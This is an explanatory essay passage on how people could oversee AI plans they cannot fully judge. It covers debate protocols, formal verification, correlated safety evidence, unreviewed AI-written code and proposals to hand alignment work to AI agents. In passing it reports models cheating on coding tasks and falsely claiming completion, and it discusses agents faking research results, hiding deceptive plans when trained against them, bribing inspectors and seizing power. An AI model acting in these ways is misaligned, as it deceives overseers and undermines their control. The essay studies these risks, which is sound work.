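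Barnes and Christiano had a dishonest debater in mind, but an honest system could produce the same kind of argument by accident. It might believe all 10 billion statements in the argument but be wrong about one of them. Its opponent might have a strong feeling that the plan won't work but be unable to say why.

Leike replies that a human judge could learn how the quick tests for prime numbers work and accept their result as evidence, so the critic wouldn't have to find a factor. If a system can offer only a reliable intuition, he would discard its work. This rule would be safe if people followed it, but he acknowledges that they might lose a lot by doing so, because they would have to use less efficient alternatives or do the work themselves. He considers an AI that designs an effective drug by predicting human biology but can't explain its predictions. Trials might miss side effects that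 appear very slowly, so people couldn't check the drug or use it safely.

### Giving probabilities instead of pointing

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a way around the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, not which of them is false. The prover then picks an estimate it thinks is wrong, and they argue about that one.

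In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. If exactly one range contains the smaller factor and the prover doesn't know which, the prover can't show that any of these estimates should be higher. Yet together the estimates imply that the original claim is false. The dishonest side therefore gains nothing from making an error too hard for either side to find.

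Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can always win if its argument is stable and it can break its claim into smaller problems that the systems can solve. An argument is stable, roughly, if small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims don't make much difference to the conclusion.

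Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. If each step is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, the conclusion is about 90 per cent likely, but if each is 99 per cent likely, that falls to about 37 per cent. The prover and the estimator would have to settle a difference of less than one percentage point on every step, so this argument isn't stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who has run enough tests on new code to show that it probably works, even if any single test is doubtful. That argument can hold despite some disagreement about its parts.

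The prover needs only one stable argument for each true claim, and if it can't find one, the judge rejects the claim. So the method errs on the side of safety, but it may reject good plans. Nobody knows whether claims about keeping control of a powerful AI usually have stable arguments. Security often depends on many things all being right, because an attacker needs only one flaw. An honest system might have a correct argument that its plan is safe and still have the judge reject it.

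### What judges have managed so far

Experiments with judges have had encouraging results on easier problems. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI systems argue about questions on a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after reading the debates, compared with 60 per cent without help. When the judges were language models weaker than the debaters, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 per cent. The debaters could show verified quotations from the story, which gave the judges something to check.

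In another 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues had weak language models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Judges consistently did better after a debate than after hearing one AI argue for a randomly chosen answer. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The overseers of a superhuman plan would often be unable to understand it, which would put them in a much worse position than a judge who merely hasn't read a text.

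Criticism from an AI can help even without a formal debate. Leike reports that people found 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when a model pointed out possible problems. The model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard, so he wonders whether the people hadn't been very careful. His team also measured how often models could recognise flaws in their own answers but didn't mention them. This happened less often than he expected, but it didn't become rarer as the models got larger.

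So far, overseers have rarely needed any of this. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late 2025 essay by an Anthropic researcher, argues that people could still understand what the models of that time were doing by reading records of their behaviour. Some were so long that people wanted an AI's help with them, but none were fundamentally beyond human judgement. It is therefore hard to learn from current systems how well debate would work when overseers do need it.

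### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematics has the clearest examples of people checking something they don't understand. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI can write a proof so precisely that a simple program can check every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the author was dishonest or no human can follow the proof. Leike suggests that an AI that only produced such proofs would be fairly safe and still very useful.

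Suppose an AI company published 700 new mathematical results by one of its models, some with Lean proofs and some without. Experts would have to check the results without Lean proofs by reading each argument and looking for mistakes. If an expert took a week to check each result this way, checking all 700 would take more than 13 years of work. For a result with a Lean proof, experts would mainly need to read the theorem statement and make sure it meant what they thought it meant.

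Even a simple statement of what to prove can be wrong. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, so the company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This mistake is easy to spot because everyone knows what sorting is, but nobody has a comparable definition of "this plan leaves people in control". A definition might require a human to approve every major change, but people could meet that condition indefinitely by approving whatever the AI proposed.

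Some researchers still think that proof should be central to AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe systems with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a limit on the chance that it won't.

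This approach is attractive because people wouldn't have to understand or trust the AI, however strange it was. The AI could even help write the proof. People would need to understand only the specification and the world model, which stay the same as AI systems become more capable. A proof also covers every case the world model describes, while testing covers only the cases somebody tries.

The weak point is whatever the model leaves out. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge calculated that it could withstand a strong, steady wind. They didn't consider that wind might make the deck twist back and forth, and in 1940 this twisting destroyed the bridge in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. A machine-checked proof based on the same model would have been valid, and the bridge would still have fallen. A world model for an economic plan would have to describe how millions of people would respond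 to the plan, which nobody can do accurately even for a change in the price of petrol.

Wentworth has a similar objection about values. He imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him in the long run. He doesn't understand his own values well enough to check the proof's assumptions about them, so every step could be valid and the fridge could still be the wrong one. He also says that writing down exactly what a program should do is usually at least as much work as writing the program. He expects a security expert would be very suspicious of a verifier's assumptions.

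These objections are strong against attempts to prove that a whole plan is good, but weaker against more modest proofs. A government could ask for a proof that the manual switch in a substation always overrides the software, or that no update can remove this feature without two officials' keys. Engineers can state these requirements exactly and understand them. Someone would still have to check that the real switch matched the one in the model. The proof would then rule out one way of losing control of the grid, although it would not show whether anybody still knew how to run the grid by hand.

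### When every study is right and the conclusion is wrong

Most plans won't come with a proof or a single decisive argument. Overseers will have many tests, experiments and reports, and somebody will have to judge what they show as a whole. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could go catastrophically wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. They are researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, and include Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018.

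A company might use one generation of AI agents to help find out whether the next generation is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of its own. The agents would run experiments and write papers, which people and agents would use to produce a safety assessment that estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company would put the new agents to work, and they would help assess the generation after that.

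Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents aren't scheming, but not that they're always honest. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of its attempts. People can still catch most such errors fairly easily. The more troubling part of the argument would apply even to agents that never said anything false.

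People cannot safely test whether a powerful AI would misbehave if it had the chance. They have to study something else, such as how it behaves in an artificial test or how a smaller model with a planted fault behaves, and then judge how much this tells them about the powerful AI. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "fuzzy" task because there are no clear criteria for a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction.

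Scientists have often made such mistakes. In the 19th century most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, and they gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists were able to correct the mistake because experiments kept exposing errors, and the mistake killed no one. A company that wrongly concluded that its AI was safe might not get the chance to correct its mistake.

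A safety assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is careful and accurate. Suppose ten studies look for signs of a danger, and each would miss it 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 10 million cases. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and none can detect the danger if it is. All ten will then miss the danger at least 5 per cent of the time. Each study's overall miss rate is still 20 per cent, so no single study looks less reliable than before.

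| Number of studies | Chance that all miss the danger if they are independent | Chance that all miss it if they share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

With the shared theory, the danger is almost 500,000 times more likely to go undetected in all ten studies. Another thousand studies based on that theory wouldn't help, because the risk can't fall below the 5 per cent chance that the theory is false. Overseers could fully understand every study and confirm every result, and still be far too confident if they didn't notice that the studies all relied on the same theory.

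Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, partly because copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots. The agents could also produce far more papers than people have time to compare. Their mistakes might be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model it was evaluating. And since developers train agents to produce work that people approve, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

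Shared assumptions can also fail without warning. Many papers might assume that a model can't influence its own training. If the next generation of models learned to influence theirs, all those papers would become unreliable at once, including ones that had been right about every earlier model.

Debate could help with part of this, because a critic could point out that all ten studies depend on one theory, and a judge could confirm it in an afternoon without being able to assess the experiments. But the judge would then have to decide how likely the theory is to be false, and an expert might say either 1 or 20 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues also note that debate normally breaks a claim into parts that fit together by simple logic. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, and they don't think any existing method combines these well.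 Debate also won't reveal the shared assumption if nobody, including the critic, has thought of it.

A company could instead ask an agent to choose the few most important studies, so that people had less to combine, but they would then have to trust the agent's choice. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, and this might help with the connections they know about. Overseers could also refuse to believe any risk estimate much lower than the chance that its main assumptions are wrong. That would be wise, but if the lowest figure they could honestly reach were 5 per cent, they would still have to decide whether to accept that risk of losing control.

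Researchers can test some of these ideas on problems where they already know the answer. The Anthropic researcher's essay recommends building models with deliberate faults and seeing which methods detect them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, with its own AI assistants, could try to find them. They also suggest giving non-experts problems that experts can judge, and measuring how much each oversight method helps.

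They also propose having an agent replace a huge body of research with a few new studies that people have time to read. Developers would score the new studies by how well a different agent could use them to predict the original papers' conclusions. But if the original papers all shared a false assumption, the new studies would get the best score by preserving it.

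## Why would people defer to plans they cannot judge, and when is that reasonable?

The argument that honesty isn't enough assumes that overseers approve plans they can't evaluate, when they could reject every plan they don't understand. People who expect overseers to defer anyway usually think AI systems will produce work much faster than anyone can judge it, and that whoever stops to check will fall behind. Software companies already have a mild form of this problem, because AI now writes code faster than people can read it.

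### Code that nobody reviews

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company set out to double its engineers' output within a year by using AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

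| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to have, it now had about 310. The number that got no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

This seems to have happened because conscientious reviewers had too much to read, not because they were less careful with AI's work. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, got about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get through review.

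The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is a reason to be less alarmed. Human reviewers may never have caught many serious mistakes, or the AI reviewers may have caught them just as well. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but note that these measures wouldn't reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes impossible to maintain.

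Studies of open-source software suggest that the problem isn't limited to one company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI's help were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. When people do review AI-written code, it may take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human-written code, although He et al. found no such difference.

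It can be reasonable to accept code that nobody has read. Suppose an engineer has AI agents translate 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. If she could review 400 lines an hour, reading it all once would take her about 31 working weeks. But the new program should do exactly what the old one did, so she can run both on thousands of inputs and compare the results. A government can't check a new economic plan this way, because it has no old version that already gives the right answers.

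### From tomorrow's forecast to a thirty-year plan

People may also defer to a system because it has often been right. Suppose an energy ministry uses an AI to forecast the next day's demand for electricity. After 700 forecasts without a serious mistake, officials can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.5 per cent of its forecasts will be seriously wrong, as long as conditions stay the same. They let it schedule a year's repairs, and when that also goes well, they ask it which power stations to build over the next thirty years and who should control them.

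Each task looks like a small step from the one before, but the 700 forecasts provide very little evidence of how well the system will do the last task. Even if one in five of its thirty-year plans would go badly wrong after a decade, its record after two years could be perfect. The staff in *AI 2027* come to trust Agent-3 in much the same way.

When an AI has a good record, people also check its work less often, and the experts who used to do the forecasting retire or find other jobs. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing AI safety research to systems of nearly human ability might seem fine at first, and that people could easily become complacent.

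A company might therefore hand over control without ever deciding to. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, imagines AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, as much as 5,000 people could do in an eight-hour day. A human researcher might still approve the results, but she would have no idea if the agents were faking them. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a draft plan for a careful AI company, says most companies will probably build more capable systems too quickly and keep people nominally in charge until those people are too slow to follow what is happening. The plan favours handing over control deliberately, at a point decided in advance.

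### A small risk taken a hundred times

Suppose each plan that people approve has a 1 per cent chance of permanently ending their control, independently of the others. If they approve 100 plans, the chance that they lose control is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An official might reasonably have approved any one of those plans, for instance if the expected benefit was a cure for a common cancer. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, each plan's risk could be only about 0.01 per cent, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure a risk that small in a plan they didn't understand.

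The 63 per cent figure depends heavily on the risks being independent, so it fits better if the system is aligned but makes unrelated mistakes. If the only danger is instead a 1 per cent chance that the system is misaligned and will seize power at its first opportunity, 100 approvals carry a total risk of about 1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes with the first few.

Overseers could protect themselves by setting a limit on the total risk in advance. If they accepted a 5 per cent risk over ten years, each approval would use up part of it, and they would stop approving plans once they had used it all. They would still need to estimate the risks, but they would no longer judge each plan in isolation.

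Refusing plans can also be dangerous. A government that turned down 100 plans might have turned down the one that would have prevented a pandemic.

### What it costs to say no

| Alternative to deferring | Main cost | When it is most practical |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the plan | People lose its benefits | The problem can wait |
| Slow down until people can evaluate it | Less careful rivals may get ahead | Rivals slow down too |
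| Accept only plans that people understand | People lose good plans they can't follow | Many useful plans are simple |
| Use weaker systems | Some problems stay unsolved | The weaker systems are good enough |
| Make people more capable | It takes years and carries risks of its own | There is plenty of time |

None of these is impossible, so deference isn't strictly unavoidable. Competition between countries, as in Christiano's 2021 story, mainly makes the alternatives more expensive.

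Even a leading AI company could refuse to continue, an option the draft plan calls "self immolation". The company would stop making its systems more capable, let its rivals overtake it, and put all its resources into safety methods that others could use. This would also show governments that it was seriously worried. But the rivals might not use its methods, and according to the plan, a chief executive would probably never agree. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* also lists self-destruction as an outcome a cautious developer might aim for, along with a long coordinated pause.

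If a company insisted on understanding everything, better systems would soon stop helping it much. The draft plan predicts that beyond a certain level of ability, people would have to hold the AI back until they understood enough of its work to trust it. But an AI at that level could still be very useful. In *AI 2027*, people can mostly follow Safer-1's reasoning, and Safer-1 still makes AI research much faster, though not as fast as Agent-4 does.

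The last alternative is to help people keep up. One method would be to copy human brains into computers, where they could think much faster. The draft plan suggests, with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars. Others hope to raise human intelligence biologically. Someone who helped write *AI 2040*, a scenario from the same team, replied that doing this for most people would take at least 30 years, and that a few enhanced people might build dangerous AI faster.

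### Doctors and engineers

People already defer to experts they can't follow. I couldn't check an engineer's calculations for a bridge, but I drive across it anyway. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is often rational. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If they had refused to believe anything they couldn't check, they could never have written the paper. He concluded that someone can have good reason to believe a claim because they have good reason to think that somebody else has good reason to believe it.

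If Hardwig is right, overseers don't have enough reason to reject an AI's plan just because they can't evaluate it. But they need good reasons to trust the AI, and some of the reasons people trust doctors and engineers apply less well to AI.

A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another surgeon who trained elsewhere and has nothing to gain by agreeing. If no human understands a plan, the second opinion has to come from another AI, which may make the same mistake if it is a copy of the first or learned from much the same data.

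Experts also suffer if they are careless. A surgeon can lose her licence, and an engineer's firm can go bankrupt. A court could make an AI company pay for most kinds of harm, but not for harm that left people unable to enforce the judgment. Clymer suggests rewarding the AI agents themselves, for example with bonuses for reporting each other's misbehaviour or a share of the company's profits. He thinks this would give less assurance than his other proposals. It would work only if the agents believed the promises and didn't all want the same thing.

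Deferring to experts is reasonable partly because they usually want what their clients want. A pilot wants to land safely because she is on the plane too. Clymer thinks most human inspectors would report an AI that offered them a bribe to help it gain power, because accepting would risk their jobs, they already have good lives, and the AI might not keep its word. An AI whose developers plan to delete it in three months might have much less to lose.

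A surgeon who has replaced 500 hips has shown that she can probably replace the next one. An AI might have an equally good record of designing drugs or predicting the weather, but no AI has run an economy for fifty years while leaving people in control.

People also defer to doctors only on narrow questions, such as how to replace a hip. When the whole profession is wrong, as it was about bloodletting, other people can eventually correct it. It is therefore reasonable to defer to an AI on many medical or engineering questions, as long as people can check its results and change their minds. Both would be much harder under a plan that gave the AI lasting control of their power supply or their army.

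An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, defends a much larger handover. It argues that the quality of decisions may matter more than whether people take part in them, because those decisions could affect billions of times more beings than there are people alive. Humans might keep the resources near them and stay involved in the decisions they care about most. But people who accepted this argument would still have to work out which AI would make good decisions before putting it in charge. Some people also think governing themselves is valuable even if they do it rather badly.

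### Clymer's two conditions

In 2025 Clymer set out conditions for "passing the buck" to AI. He wants human safety researchers to make themselves unnecessary by building AI agents that can safely do the rest of the work. He asks whether this would be safer than keeping people in charge, not whether it would be safe in absolute terms. Human overseers leak secrets, make mistakes and might help a misaligned system, so removing them could sometimes reduce the danger.

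The first condition is that the agents are more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires. To test this, researchers would work alongside the agents for months. They could also remove all of 2024's AI safety research from an agent's training data and see whether the agent could rediscover the results. Clymer expects this condition to be fairly easy to check.

The second condition is that the agents are more trustworthy than those people, meaning that they are about as safe as they appear in tests and will stay that way until the job is finished. This is harder to check because the job might take a human team many years and be far more complicated than any test. Clymer proposes that people check the first agents on short tasks, and that those agents then test themselves or their successors on slightly longer ones, and so on. Oversight would therefore increase and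 improve as the systems become more capable.

In a discussion of the proposal, Clymer gave the example of an AI that faithfully imitates Yudkowsky working for three months. It would help create an AI that could imitate him working for six months, which would help create one that could manage a year. After eight doublings, the latest AI could do 64 years of his work. No step would be very large, so Clymer thinks each AI would mainly have to make sure that the next one wasn't pretending to be safe.

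If each step had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the original aims, eight steps in a row would preserve them about 66 per cent of the time. Clymer replies that errors needn't add up like this. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the middle after a small push, and good agents might likewise repair small faults in their successors. He admits he doesn't know whether they would, but argues that the agents could investigate the question at least as well as people could.

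Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. Suppose a foundation worries too little about AI and runs essay contests to find its own mistakes, but the judges always give the prize to someone who says there is even less to worry about. An AI trained on their decisions would also learn to reassure them. Clymer replied that developers could train an AI to change its mind in response to evidence as the most reasonable people do, without teaching it their present conclusions. This would be better, but the developers would still have to recognise reasonable people.

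Another critic asked what developers should do when they catch an AI planning to deceive them. Training it until the signs disappear may only teach it to hide them. Clymer agreed that preventing this sort of pretence is the main problem to solve, and suggested training against one detection method and using another to check whether the training had worked.

A third objection would apply even if every AI were honest. An AI could be honest and considerate in every test, then make bad moral judgements about problems that nobody had faced before. Similarly, a sincerely kind musician put in charge of the economy could get terrible results because he lacked a skill that his old job didn't require. Clymer would require the agents to show that they were as skilled as the best human experts. He also thinks they could avoid many of these judgements by following instructions and leaving people free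 to decide later.

Comparing AI oversight only with human oversight leaves out the option of stopping. If human oversight carried a 40 per cent risk of disaster and AI oversight 30 per cent, the handover would meet Clymer's standard, but stopping might be far better than either.

### Starting with work that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has the more limited goal of developing AI systems that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People could use such systems without handing over control, by evaluating the research as it came out and stepping in when they found a problem.

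Carlsmith says three things have to go right. People must be able to evaluate the research. They must either prevent the systems from scheming or get good work out of them anyway. They also need enough time, staff and computing power.

He would begin with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, since scientists have a fairly good record of judging such work. For example, AI systems could run thousands of tests of methods for detecting deception. People could then use the best methods to evaluate what he calls conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking about it, such as an argument about how a future AI would behave if it could take over. He compares such questions to philosophy, where people rarely settle their disagreements.

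This seems a better starting point than asking people to trust AI with everything at once. But people might get stuck at the second stage. Carlsmith himself doubts that AI help would enable ordinary online workers to judge new string theory research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that many accurate experiments can still lead to a badly mistaken safety assessment.

A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that research on making AI more capable may always be easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can eventually measure the success of capabilities research by their revenue, and they can try again if they fail. With alignment research, they have to rely on human judgement and might not get a second chance. If so, AI systems could improve faster than the methods for overseeing them, however much effort goes into alignment.

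### A treaty first

Carlsmith's and Clymer's approaches both take time, which a company in a close race may not have. The draft plan described earlier is for a company with a lead of one to 12 months. It recommends pausing when the systems are capable enough to take over the research, and using most of the lead to make them trustworthy. Even so, it describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome.

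They wrote it to accompany the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the team presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. Its preferred course, Plan A, starts with the United States and China agreeing to prevent a sudden explosion in AI capabilities, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks people will more likely than not lose control if the present race continues, partly because the AI systems' work would be too complex for people to understand.

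Under the plan, each country can check that the other is complying. Both countries count computer chips, install monitoring devices in each other's data centres, and put their newest computers where the other could destroy them if the agreement broke down. The centres that train the most advanced systems publish their methods. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that each country could then take time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

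In the scenario, people needn't give up much prosperity for this slowdown, since the average person still becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s. That figure comes from the team's own economic model, but it suggests that the slowdown would have to be severe before it left anyone in need.

Plan A also ends with people handing control to AI systems. According to *Executive summary*, a blogger's account of the plan, they do this once they are certain that the systems are fully aligned. In the comments under *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors agreed that making AI wise enough about philosophical questions may be very difficult and won't happen by default. He hoped that people would make progress during the many years they would spend with systems of roughly human ability. Those years would give people a much longer record to judge by and more time to notice harms that develop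 slowly. But the record would cover only human-level systems, and people would have to guess how well its lessons applied to more powerful ones.

Some critics think Plan A allows too much research. If scientists published a way to build superintelligence with ordinary computers, counting the chips in large data centres would no longer protect anyone. One critic would therefore restrict what researchers can publish. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. The author conceded that Plan S, which is also in the scenario and would freeze AI capabilities for much longer, might be better than Plan A.

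Another critic has more doubts about the people who interpret the monitoring than about the monitoring itself. Monitors can show that a data centre is using too much power, but somebody has to decide whether this is an accounting error or a secret project. In some of the failures that the scenario's own appendix describes, the monitoring works perfectly, but regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee, or leaders approve an AI because they want to believe that their programme has succeeded.
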